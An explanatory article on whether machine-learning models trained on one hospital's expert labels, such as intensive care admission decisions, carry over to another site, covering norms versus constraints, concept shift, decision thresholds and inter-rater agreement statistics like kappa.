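# Transferring Expert Judgments and Norms Learned at One Institution to Other Sites

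## Background: models trained on one institution's experts

Organisations train machine-learning models on the judgments of their own experts, usually to get those judgments faster or at hours when no expert is free. Such a model predicts the answer the experts would give to a new case. Once it works, other organisations want to use it too, but their experts may judge by different standards, in which case the model may not be useful to them.

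Hospitals A and B are imaginary. Hospital A is large and has plenty of intensive care beds. Its specialists labeled several thousand emergency patients' records "admit to intensive care" or "do not admit". Engineers trained a model on those labels, and it now agrees with A's specialists about most new patients. Hospital B is smaller and often has only one or two intensive care beds free. Its doctors are also more reluctant to send very old patients to intensive care, partly because local families tend not to want it and partly out of habit. B has nobody to spare for labeling thousands of records, so A's model looks attractive.

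A is the source site, the institution whose experts supplied the judgments the model learned from. B is the target site, the institution that wants to use the model. Each "admit" or "do not admit" is an expert label, an expert's recorded judgment on a case.

### How a model learns from experts

In the simplest arrangement, each case is a list of recorded facts, such as age, blood pressure, oxygen level and diagnosis. The model turns this list into a probability of "admit". Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it assigns high probabilities to the patients the specialists admitted and low probabilities to the rest.

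This procedure takes no account of why a specialist said "admit". Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) argue in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if people labelled scans by looking at the image, the model learns to reproduce their labelling, not the anatomy underneath. *Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Cirrhosis*, a study at a single referral hospital, similarly cautions that its predictions of intensive care admission mostly predict agreement with the hospital's triage rule, and that the admissions may also reflect how many beds were free. A score of 0.7 from A's model therefore means that A's specialists would admit about seven in ten such patients, not that seven in ten would benefit from admission.

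Some judgments are comparisons. For example, A's specialists might read two draft care plans for the same patient and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to give each plan a score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a specialist prefers plan 1 to plan 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two plans' scores. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons therefore cannot determine what a single score means on its own.

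Chatbot developers shape what a chatbot writes with reward models trained on human preferences, which can come from a small group. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the group was about 40 contractors, according to *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such preferences as ground truth. Raters follow instructions, are influenced by their culture and often hurry, and they sometimes prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

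A hospital can also skip the labelling and train a model on what its doctors did, an approach called imitation learning or behavioural cloning. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) used records from a children's hospital in Dallas of 78 courses of treatment with ECMO, a machine that supports patients whose heart or lungs are failing. The records did not list the doctors' adjustments, so the team inferred them, counting a rise of more than 25 mmHg in a child's arterial oxygen pressure within an hour as a decision to raise it. Some of these inferred decisions may well have been changes in the child's body that no doctor caused.

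Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, describes the more general difficulty that a model that imitates clinicians is trained to match their policy as closely as possible, with no term for the patient's welfare in its objective. If every doctor in a community prescribed statins based on cholesterol level alone, the model would do the same, regardless of the effect on patients' hearts. Weisenthal still sees some value in imitation, since departing from standard practice can also cause problems.

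### Norms and constraints

A's labels contain medical knowledge that B wants, but they also reflect A's norms and constraints, which B may not want. A norm is a standard that people within an institution share for how to judge or handle a given kind of case, such as not putting patients over 90 on ventilators. A constraint is a limit on what a site can do, such as having only six beds or a limited set of drugs in its pharmacy. It shapes decisions but is not a value.

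Two hospitals can agree exactly on a patient's chance of survival and still disagree about whether to admit them. Medical decision analysis, which Yu and colleagues want to revive for AI, separates the probability of an outcome from its utility (the value someone places on it), whereas an expert label combines the two.

Hospitals can differ a lot in which patients their doctors judge eligible for intensive care. Boumendil, Angus and colleagues (2012), in *Variability of Intensive Care Admission Decisions for the Very Elderly*, followed patients aged 80 and over who came to emergency departments around Paris with conditions that might call for intensive care. The share judged eligible ranged from 5.6% at one hospital to 38.8% at another. Adjusting for how ill and frail the patients were did not shrink the differences between hospitals, and bed occupancy did not explain them. For two similar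 patients at two randomly chosen hospitals, the odds of being judged eligible were typically 2.25 times as high at one hospital as at the other. Different norms are the natural explanation, but this is not certain, because the study included only 36% of the possible candidates at one hospital and 88% at another, and the patients it missed may not have been typical.

Bed availability does affect admissions at other hospitals. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* (Robert, Coudroy and colleagues, 2015) compared ten French intensive care units. Those that usually had room admitted 80.1% of the patients referred to them, and those short of beds admitted 61.6%. Doctors turned away 6.3% of patients as "too sick to benefit" in the first group and 9.0% in the second. That reason appears to be a medical judgment about the patient, yet doctors gave it more often where beds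 were scarce. The gap is small and the units may have differed in other ways, but a Canadian study that the paper cites found a similar pattern. Hospital B therefore could not isolate medical judgment just by excluding the refusals marked "no bed", because the remaining refusals may also reflect bed shortages.

In extreme cases, a label reflects no expert judgment. *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission* covers patients on ventilators at 546 Japanese hospitals, 346 of which had no intensive care beds. A model trained on data from one of those 346 hospitals would learn never to admit anyone to intensive care. Adjusting for patients' characteristics removed 2.3% of the variation between hospitals. Adjusting also for hospitals' characteristics, notably whether they had intensive care beds, removed 95.2%.

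Norms are harder to find than bed counts because they are often unwritten. *Applying journey mapping and human-centered design to improve critical care delivery* reports on workshops at a US veterans' hospital, where staff said that admission varied with the preferences of individual clinicians and blamed the lack of explicit criteria. Some were not sure whether criteria existed. Outside guidelines exist, but *Factors potentially associated with the decision of admission*, a survey of Brazilian physicians, notes that they have produced no international consensus.

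### Covariate shift and concept shift

Here x is everything in a patient's record and y is the label. Two sites can differ in how often each kind of case occurs, P(x), or in which label a given case gets, P(y | x).

In covariate shift, the mix of cases differs between sites, but the same case would receive the same label at either site. Suppose a quarter of B's emergency patients are over 85, compared with a tenth of A's. If B's doctors would label each of those patients as A's would, this is only covariate shift. Castro and colleagues call it population shift and consider it the favourable case, because a predictor from one site is equally valid at the other. This requires the source data to cover the kinds of patient treated at the target site. If A never had a patient over 95, its model's predictions for such patients are guesses. Covariate shift is common. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis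 prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive care datasets in pairs and found clear differences in 37% to 60% of the 48 measurements it examined.

Under concept shift, the same recorded case would receive a different label at the other site. Suppose an 88-year-old woman who lives alone arrives at Hospital A with pneumonia and falling oxygen levels, and the specialists admit her to intensive care. Doctors at Hospital B would have treated her on an ordinary ward based on the same record. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which whether a news story counts as "local" depends on where the newspaper is.

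A difference in norms is a concept shift because the norm belongs to the institution and does not appear in the patient's record, so the same record gets a different label at a different institution. Giving extra weight to A's older patients to match B's intake will not help, because those patients still have A's labels. Castro and colleagues call this kind of shift annotation shift and see no clear solution unless someone can say how the labelling differs. Otherwise, the remedy may be to relabel at least some of the cases, which they admit is tedious.

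Whether a difference in constraints looks like concept shift depends on what the record includes. If it leaves out the number of free beds, a shortage at B also looks like concept shift. If A had recorded the free beds at every decision, that number would be part of x. Then, if doctors at both hospitals respond to a shortage in the same way, the difference between the sites would be covariate shift, because B would just have more days with one bed left. Better records can therefore make part of the problem easier, but for a difference in norms the model also needs labels from B.

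Concept shift is also hard to notice. B can find a covariate shift without any labels by comparing its patients with A's. It needs its own labels to find a concept shift, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains. Two hospitals could have identical patients and admission rates and still disagree about which patients to admit.

This is why tests at the source site provide so little evidence of how well a model will transfer. The Dallas team had few treatment courses, so it sensibly tested its models on each one after training on all the others. But every course came from the same hospital, so the test cannot show how the models would perform elsewhere. That requires external validation, which means testing a model on data from a site that took no part in its development.

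One thing to check there is calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose A's model gives a score of 0.7 to each of 100 pneumonia patients in their late eighties. If A's specialists would admit 70 of them, the model is well calibrated at A. If B's doctors would admit 30, it is badly calibrated at B. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* lists differences in care protocols among the causes of this kind of failure. B should not necessarily count it as the model's error, because A's doctors may be right about these patients and B's wrong.

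### Conditions, evidence and stability

Three bodies of research bear on B's decision, and none is enough alone. One is the theory of transportability, which gives conditions under which a quantity is transportable, meaning that one can compute its value at the target site from stated assumptions, the source data and whatever data the target provides. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats, or what might go wrong, and seldom stated "licensing assumptions", or what would have to be true for a result to carry over.

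Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, one can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and reweight by New York's ages. The researcher must state that assumption in a causal diagram (a selection diagram) that marks where the two places may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim studied the effects of treatments, not experts' opinions, but Castro and colleagues later applied the same diagrams to labelled medical images, which is much closer to B's situation.

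Clinical studies at several hospitals give evidence of how models perform when they are moved to a new site. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on images from Emory University after training it on the labels of a single radiologist at Duke University. The radiologist had labelled the margin, or edge, of each mass by whether it looked well defined, blurred or spiky. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC for margins fell from 0.95 to 0.63. For cancer, which biopsy determines, it fell from 0.84 to 0.74, with overlapping confidence intervals.

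Judgments transferred less well than factual findings, and Moffett and colleagues think disagreement between radiologists likely played a significant part. It was probably not the only cause. Emory's scanners came from a different mix of manufacturers, its software processed the images differently, and the two test sets held only 78 and 103 images. Other studies compare a system's advice with local doctors' choices, as hospitals in several countries did with IBM's cancer system, Watson for Oncology.

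Research on disagreement between raters shows how stable the judgments B would import are. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from 11 consultants at one Glasgow intensive care unit, who each judged the severity of the same 60 cases. The team trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from an outside database. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.255 on a kappa statistic, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. Sixty cases is very little to train on, so some of this disagreement is probably noise and not a difference of opinion. Even so, a model trained on a different consultant's ratings might have given another hospital rather different advice.

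Hospital B must therefore first work out what A's labels contain and how far A's specialists agreed with one another. It must then choose whose norm the model should follow, because until it does there is no right answer to test against. Then it can ask whether the judgments can transfer at all, estimate the model's fit before it has its own labels, measure that fit against its own doctors' judgments and its patients' outcomes, and adapt the model where it fits poorly.

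## Working out what the experts' labels contain

A specialist at Hospital A admitted the 88-year-old woman with pneumonia to intensive care. The record holds one word, "admit", but at least five things could have gone into it. The specialist had a belief about how likely she was to get much worse on an ordinary ward, and values, here a view of how bad it would be to leave her there wrongly compared with giving her a bed she did not need. There were constraints, such as the number of free beds that evening. The specialist may have followed a local convention without weighing anything, such as a house rule that anyone who needs more than a certain amount of oxygen goes to intensive care. Or the label may be a slip, because tired people misread charts and click the wrong box.

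Of these, Hospital B mainly wants the belief. Nobody wants the slips, although random ones mostly average out over thousands of records.

Conventions are easy to overlook because they look like facts. Yu and colleagues note that in the United States, a child's growth hormone level after a stimulation test counts as normal above 10, while many other countries use 7. They describe a short 14-year-old boy whose level peaks at 8. His result is below normal in the United States and normal in those other countries, even if all his doctors agree about his body and his prospects. Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the controversy over treating such a boy comes from values. He might think a possible two centimetres of height is worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor disagrees.

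### The decision threshold

A simple calculation shows how beliefs and values combine. Let p be the probability that a patient needs intensive care. Let B be the benefit of admitting someone who needs it (a quantity, not the hospital), and C the cost of admitting someone who does not. Compared with leaving the patient on the ward, admission gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when

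pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the doctor should admit when

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It depends only on the ratio of B to C, so using it doesn't require putting a price on a life.

Suppose Hospital A weighs the benefit of a needed admission against the harm of a needless one as 9 to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.10. Hospital B worries more about needless admissions and weighs them as 7 to 3, which gives a threshold of 0.30. Now take a patient whose risk both hospitals estimate at 0.20. At Hospital A the expected benefit of admission is 0.20 × 9 = 1.8 and the expected harm is 0.80 × 1 = 0.8, so the patient gets a bed. At Hospital B the figures are 1.4 and 2.4, so the patient stays on the ward.

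A shortage of beds can also move the threshold. When only one bed is left, a needless admission may keep out somebody who needs it, so C goes up. If C triples at Hospital A, from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to 3/12, or 0.25, and the same patient stays on the ward there too. Hospital A's values have not changed, but the verdicts would seem to reflect a stricter norm if the bed count were not recorded.

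Hospital B can find its own ratio by asking its doctors. Yu and colleagues describe a method from decision analysis called the standard gamble. A person chooses between the certainty of living some number of years in poorer health and a gamble that gives either the same number of years in normal health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference, and the odds at that point show how much the person values the poorer state of health. A similar interview would work for admissions. If Hospital B's doctors are indifferent about admitting a patient whose stated risk is 0.30, their ratio must be 7 to 3. Yu and colleagues caution that answers to such questions depend on how the interviewer frames them and can fail to reflect how people decide in real situations.

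### What the verdicts leave out

If Hospital A's specialists are perfectly consistent, Hospital B cannot adapt A's model to its own needs by raising the admission cut-off, for example from a score of 0.5 to 0.9. The specialists admit everyone with a risk above 0.10 and nobody below it. A model that has learned this rule perfectly gives a score of 1 to every patient above 0.10 and 0 to the rest. Patients with risks of 0.15 and 0.80 therefore get the same score, and no cut-off can separate them.

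The table shows this for five patients. Its last column covers a case in which A's specialists disagree.

| Patient's risk | Hospital A (threshold 0.10) | Hospital B (threshold 0.30) | Score from a model of A's consistent verdicts | Score if four specialists at A use thresholds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | ward | ward | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | admit | ward | 1 | 0.50 |
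| 0.25 | admit | ward | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | admit | admit | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | admit | admit | 1 | 1 |

Recalibration cannot help, because it rescales a model's scores, and patients with equal scores would still have equal scores afterward. More labels from Hospital A would not help either, because they would locate the line at 0.10 more precisely without adding information about the patients on either side of it.

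Some real models will produce a ranking anyway. Logistic regression, for example, scores patients by a weighted sum of their measurements, so someone far past the decision boundary scores higher than someone just past it. The ranking will be right if the true risk rises with the same weighted sum. That has to be assumed, because Hospital A's verdicts fit any other ordering of the patients above 0.10 equally well.

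A model of the risk itself does not have this problem. If Hospital A had trained a model to predict which patients turn out to need intensive care, Hospital B could use it with a threshold of 0.30 instead of 0.10. Hospital B would not need A's values, but the same record would have to carry the same risk at both hospitals, which may not be true.

Hospital A's labels can be more useful to Hospital B if A's specialists use different thresholds for admission. Suppose four specialists judge risk identically but use thresholds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and each sees a random quarter of the patients. A patient with a risk of 0.15 is above two of the four thresholds, so similar patients are admitted half the time and the model learns a score of 0.50. A patient at 0.25 scores 0.75. Hospital B can recover its own threshold of 0.30 exactly by admitting only patients who score above 0.75, since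 these are the patients A's strictest specialist would admit. Patients above 0.30 all score 1.00, so the disagreement would not help a third hospital with a threshold of 0.50.

Bed shortages can serve the same purpose. If Hospital A's threshold is 0.10 on quiet nights and 0.25 on busy ones, a patient at 0.20 gets a bed only on quiet nights, while a patient at 0.40 gets one on both quiet and busy nights.

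Slips are much less useful. If specialists click the wrong box in 5% of cases regardless of the patient, the scores become 0.95 and 0.05 and the ties remain. Small misjudgments of risk are a bit better because they produce mixed verdicts on patients near 0.10, but they give little information about patients near 0.30. The usefulness of disagreement among A's specialists therefore depends on its cause as well as its amount, and the usual statistics of agreement between raters measure only the amount.

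### Telling beliefs from values

So far we have assumed that the risks and thresholds are known. In practice, Hospital B would see only the records and the verdicts, and it could not use these to separate what A's specialists believe from what they value.

Suppose Hospital A admits exactly those patients whose true risk of needing intensive care is above 0.10. The natural reading is that its specialists judge risk correctly and weigh B to C as 9 to 1, but they would admit the same patients if they shared Hospital B's 7-to-3 values and overrated every patient's odds of needing intensive care by a factor of about 3.9. Specialists admit a patient when they judge the odds, p/(1 − p), to be above C/B. That threshold is 1/9 in the first case and 3/7 in the second, and 3/7 is about 3.9 times 1/9, so the overestimate offsets the higher threshold. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from admissions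 data alone, however much they had. In the first case, the specialists hold a norm that Hospital B may reasonably decline, whereas in the second they have made a mistake that they would presumably want to correct.

One remedy is to ask the specialists for a probability along with each verdict. This takes little effort and shows directly whether two of them disagree about the patient or about what to do. The stated probabilities may still be wrong. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists did no better on average when they also saw an AI's predictions. The paper attributes this to errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs: they gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information when they were not. Changing how radiologists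 weigh false positives against false negatives would not fix those errors.

Another remedy is to check what happened to the patients. If patients whom the specialists considered low-risk often got worse, the specialists' belief was wrong. But a hospital can observe how a patient does on the ward only if the patient stays there, so that outcome is missing for everyone it admitted. The hospital cannot infer the missing outcomes from similar-looking patients who stayed on the ward, because the doctors may have seen something at the bedside that they didn't record.

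When chance decides which expert sees which patient, as an on-call rota roughly does, each expert gets a similar mix of patients, and differences in their results come from the experts. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) used this in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of radiologists in the US veterans' health system who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases of it. If they had differed only in how they weighed false alarms against missed cases, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer, so some of them must have been worse at reading the images.

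Chan, Gentzkow and Yu built a model in which radiologists differ both in skill, meaning how accurately they read an image, and in preference, meaning how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. They estimate that variation in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. They also find that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones diagnose pneumonia more readily to avoid missing it. This makes it harder to infer norms from labels, because some of the readiness to diagnose that looks like a cautious norm comes from weak skill.

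The 39% depends on the model's assumptions about what radiologists perceive. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, examines what can be established with fewer assumptions. The method allows each decision-maker a wide range of possible preferences and any private information, such as a judge's impression of a defendant in court. If no combination of these would make the decisions sensible for someone with accurate beliefs, the decision-maker is making systematic prediction mistakes.

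If every recorded characteristic might affect the decision-maker's values, some set of values will justify practically any pattern of decisions. The same is true if the missing outcomes could be anything, because the decision-maker might have had perfect private information. To test the decisions, a researcher must therefore name some characteristics that affect the risk but not the values, and must put limits on the missing outcomes. Random assignment can supply those limits.

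Suppose a judge releases 60% of one group of defendants before trial, and 10% of those released fail to appear in court. A more lenient judge with similar defendants releases 90%, and 14% of those fail to appear. If the 10% whom the lenient judge detains would all have failed to appear, the rate for the whole group would be 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1, or 22.6%, which is the highest it could be. The stricter judge's released defendants account for 6 of those percentage points. This leaves at most 16.6 points for the 40% in detention, so no more than 41.5% of them would have failed to appear. Now suppose the stricter judge also releases people from a second group, and half of those fail to appear. The judge is then releasing riskier people from the second group while detaining safer ones from the first. If the judge weighs missed court dates against unnecessary detentions in the same way for both groups,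 no choice of weights can justify this.

Rambachan applied this kind of test to the 25 busiest judges in a sample of New York City pretrial decisions from 2008 to 2013, who had heard 243,118 cases in total. After a correction for running many tests, 20% of the judges failed even when their values could depend on the defendant's race and age. 24% failed when their values could depend on race alone or on no characteristics, and 32% failed when their values could depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. The judges who failed reacted too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants.

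These figures are lower bounds, and a judge who passes the test may still have made wrong predictions. Failing does not quite prove a mistake either, because the test also relies on the assumption about values. A judge who cared about something else in the file for its own sake, such as a defendant's past record, could fail without misjudging anybody's risk. Still, a model trained on those five judges' decisions would probably reproduce their errors, and a court elsewhere could easily mistake them for a New York norm.

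A model of the risk should not necessarily take over every decision. In Rambachan's estimates, an algorithm that replaced these judges only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk never did worse than the judges. Replacing them for all defendants made the worst-case result up to 25% worse under some ways of weighing detention against failures to appear.

Intensive care is a harder case than bail for two reasons. First, admission changes what happens to the patient, whereas Rambachan's main test assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome (an appendix extends the framework to treatments). Second, Rambachan notes that researchers studying diagnosis usually assume a doctor weighs errors the same way for every patient. That is hard to believe when the patient is 88, because reluctance to treat the very old so intensively may reflect a value rather than a judgment about risk.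 The test must then compare only patients of similar age, so it could show that Hospital A's specialists misjudge risk among the very old, but not why they treat an 88-year-old differently from a 60-year-old.

### What a written rulebook would carry over

Hospital B could ask Hospital A's specialists for written criteria instead of labels, then keep the medical parts and change the rest.

Working out what experts' labels contain includes learning how experts combine criteria into a verdict. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies cases where evaluators score several criteria and then give an overall rating, as reviewers of scientific papers do for soundness, presentation and contribution. The usual approach is a weighted sum, with a fixed weight for each criterion. Kitch and Shah prove that for some rules in which a higher score never lowers the overall rating, the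 best weighted sum predicts about as poorly as random guessing. The weights can also make the less important of two criteria look like the more important one. Their method assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating, and it uses the data to decide how strongly to favour simple weights.

On Tripadvisor hotel reviews, this method estimated the reviewers' shared rule with 54% to 69% less error than weights did. It predicted individual ratings only 8% to 12% better, because reviewers who scored the criteria identically still gave different overall ratings. The shared rule was curved, in that very bad service spoiled a stay but excellent service added little to an otherwise average one. A's specialists may well treat frailty this way, with the worst score ruling out admission whatever else is in the record, and a rulebook made of weights would get that wrong.

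A shared rule also describes the group better than it describes individual members. Kitch and Shah estimate from reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer combined the scores according to the common rule. The estimate rests on a simplified model of how the conference decides, but it suggests that applying a rulebook drawn from A's labels would fairly often mean overruling individual specialists at A.

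A consistently applied rule is not necessarily the right one. In reviews of papers from the 2024 conference, the language model GPT-4o combined its scores far more consistently than human reviewers did. The best-fitting rule left a squared error of 0.32 for GPT-4o and 1.25 for the human reviewers. But GPT-4o's rule typically differed from the human reviewers' rule by about one point on a ten-point scale.

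The discussion so far assumes that the criteria and their scores already exist, but writing the criteria down may be the harder part. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a community's preference can be put into words. They gathered 317 million real judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a joke. They used automated methods, mostly based on language models, to search for criteria that predicted these judgments and to express those criteria as computer programs or written rubrics. They then compared predictions based on the criteria with those of a full model, which learned directly from the texts and judgments.

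The written criteria predicted readers' votes on Reddit short stories with an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.792 for the full model. Since chance is 0.5, the criteria captured 57% (0.165 out of 0.292) of what the full model could predict. The share was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but much lower in peer review, where it was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The gap between the criteria and the full model tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgment.

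Spangher and colleagues found that a longer search for criteria did not close the gap for the short stories. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that no number of further criteria would take it past 0.668. Better wording and stronger judging models did not close the gap either. The researchers do not claim that what remains is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, only that they ruled out the other explanations they could test. Two annotators who read texts with large gaps often pointed to clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but often struggled to describe these qualities further.

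What the written criteria leave out affects which items rank first. When the criteria and the full model ranked different papers first in a group, the conference had accepted the full model's top paper about twice as often as the criteria's. None of the seven fields is clinical, so the percentages are weak evidence about intensive care. But doctors talk about patients who just "look ill", and a rubric could well miss that.

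Some of the experts' unwritten judgment may be bedside skill that Hospital B would want, and some may be habits peculiar to Hospital A. A rulebook leaves out both, while a model trained on the experts' labels learns both to the extent that the record reflects them. If Hospital B cares most about being able to see and change the values, I expect the rulebook to be the safer start, with a model of patients' risk alongside it to supply the medical knowledge.

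Even the written rules need interpretation. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. So Hospital B could adopt A's rulebook word for word and still admit different patients.

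## Measuring disagreement among the source experts

Another specialist at Hospital A might have kept the 88-year-old woman on the ward. If A's specialists often disagree like this, Hospital B would get a blend of their opinions, weighted by how many records each one labeled, rather than a single shared judgment.

Disagreement among Hospital A's specialists also gives Hospital B a baseline for comparing its judgments with theirs. Suppose B's doctors agree with A's specialists about 78% of patients. If A's specialists agree with one another about 97%, the two hospitals probably judge differently. If A's specialists agree with one another about only 80%, they differ from B's doctors hardly more than from one another, and there is little reason to treat the two hospitals as having separate norms.

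A's training data cannot be used to measure how much the specialists disagree if each record has only one specialist's label. Measuring it would require several specialists to label the same sample of patients without seeing one another's answers.

### Kappa and how common each label is

The plainest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of cases that two raters label alike. Some of this agreement is luck, since two specialists who tossed a coin for every patient would still agree about half of them. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two raters, allows for this:

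κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rate for each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two specialists review the same 100 patients and agree on 80 of them. If each admits 50, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "admit" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "ward", or 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If each admits 90, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.02/0.18, or about −0.11.

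The figure is negative because the two specialists refused ten patients each and had none of those patients in common. They agree about four patients in five, but all of that agreement is about patients they both accepted.

In real data, kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them, but their kappa was −0.011. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether the dogs were fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, nearly all of which they passed, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements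 were split about evenly between passes and fails, kappa rose to 0.77.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each patient, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. If three of four specialists say "admit" and the fourth doesn't, three of the six pairs agree and the patient scores 0.5. The average over patients is the observed agreement. Chance agreement comes from the pooled rate of each label. For two labels it is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the pooled rate of one label. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" in all these formulas is a modelling assumption, not an observed quantity.

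The assumption matters when raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose two specialists rank 100 patients by risk in the same order, but one admits the riskiest 30 and the other the riskiest 70. They agree on whether to admit 60 of the patients. Cohen's kappa is 0.31 and Fleiss' is 0.20, even though the specialists agree on who is sicker. Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting the maximum kappa, the highest value possible given how often each rater uses each label. Here the maximum is also 0.31, which shows that the same specialist chose to admit in every disagreement. That pattern suggests different decision thresholds, or one specialist who thinks all the patients are sicker, rather than random mistakes.

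Comparing kappas between hospitals is risky for the same reason. If each doctor at both hospitals departs at random from the house verdict for one patient in ten, two doctors at either hospital agree 82% of the time. If Hospital A's house verdict is "admit" for half its patients, its kappa is 0.64. If Hospital B's is "admit" for a tenth of its patients, its kappa is 0.39. The doctors at both hospitals are equally consistent, and B's kappa is lower only because B admits a smaller share of its patients.

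Replacing kappa with another coefficient does not solve the problem. Prevalence-adjusted kappa is 2pₒ − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale. Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance differently, but its correction also depends on how common each label is. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that looked for debt conditions in company filings. Changing the rule for which documents counted raised kappa for all six pairs of systems and lowered AC1 for all six.

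Publishing the counts, along with agreement on each label, is safer. For the dogs, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on fails, which is more informative than a kappa of 0.18. For several raters, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking kappa label by label. Best of all, doctors from both hospitals could label the same patients. This removes differences in the mix of cases, although the chance terms will still differ if one hospital admits more readily. The sample also has to be large enough, since with 60 dogs the 95% confidence interval around 0.18 ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

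### Eleven consultants in Glasgow

Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 11 Glasgow consultants' ratings to show how disagreement among the consultants affects the resulting models. The consultants rated 60 hourly snapshots of patients on a five-point scale from stable to severely unstable. Each snapshot listed the patient's adrenaline and noradrenaline doses, oxygen supplied, oxygen in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate.

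The team reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 in internal validation at Glasgow. The external test used HiRID, a database from the university hospital in Bern, with 1,300 records from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive and 1,300 from the hour before a patient died there. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The average of 0.255 counts as "minimal" agreement on the scale the team used for Cohen's kappa, while the Fleiss' kappa of 0.236 for the same predictions counts as "fair" on the scale used for Fleiss' kappa, so these verbal grades are of little use.

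Agreement was lower in Bern than in Glasgow, but the drop is hard to interpret. Half of the Bern records came from dying patients, so the models probably assigned the five ratings in different proportions there, and that alone would change kappa.

The team then treated the most stable rating as a prediction of discharge and the most severe as a prediction of death. Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for the patients about to leave and 0.267 for those about to die. When the models used five hours of readings and looser cut-offs, the figures were 0.294 and 0.579. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that clinicians agree more about who will die than about who can leave. This is plausible, since discharge depends partly on how much risk a doctor will accept and how good the ward is. But the kappas come from two different groups of patients, nobody had asked the consultants to predict discharge, and the team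 warns that the consultants gave few severe ratings.

The usual way to combine experts is a majority vote. A model trained on the consultants' most common rating for each case had an F1 score of 0.254 in Bern, meaning here that it was right about a quarter of the time. A coin flip would have been right more often, because the test counted all three middle ratings as wrong. The team then took the vote only among consultants whose ratings were "learnable", meaning that a model could reproduce them at the home site with an F1 above 0.7. Scores on that measure ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across all 11 consultants. The model trained on this selective vote scored 0.438 in Bern, better than almost every individual consultant's model, and the team recommends checking learnability before seeking a consensus.

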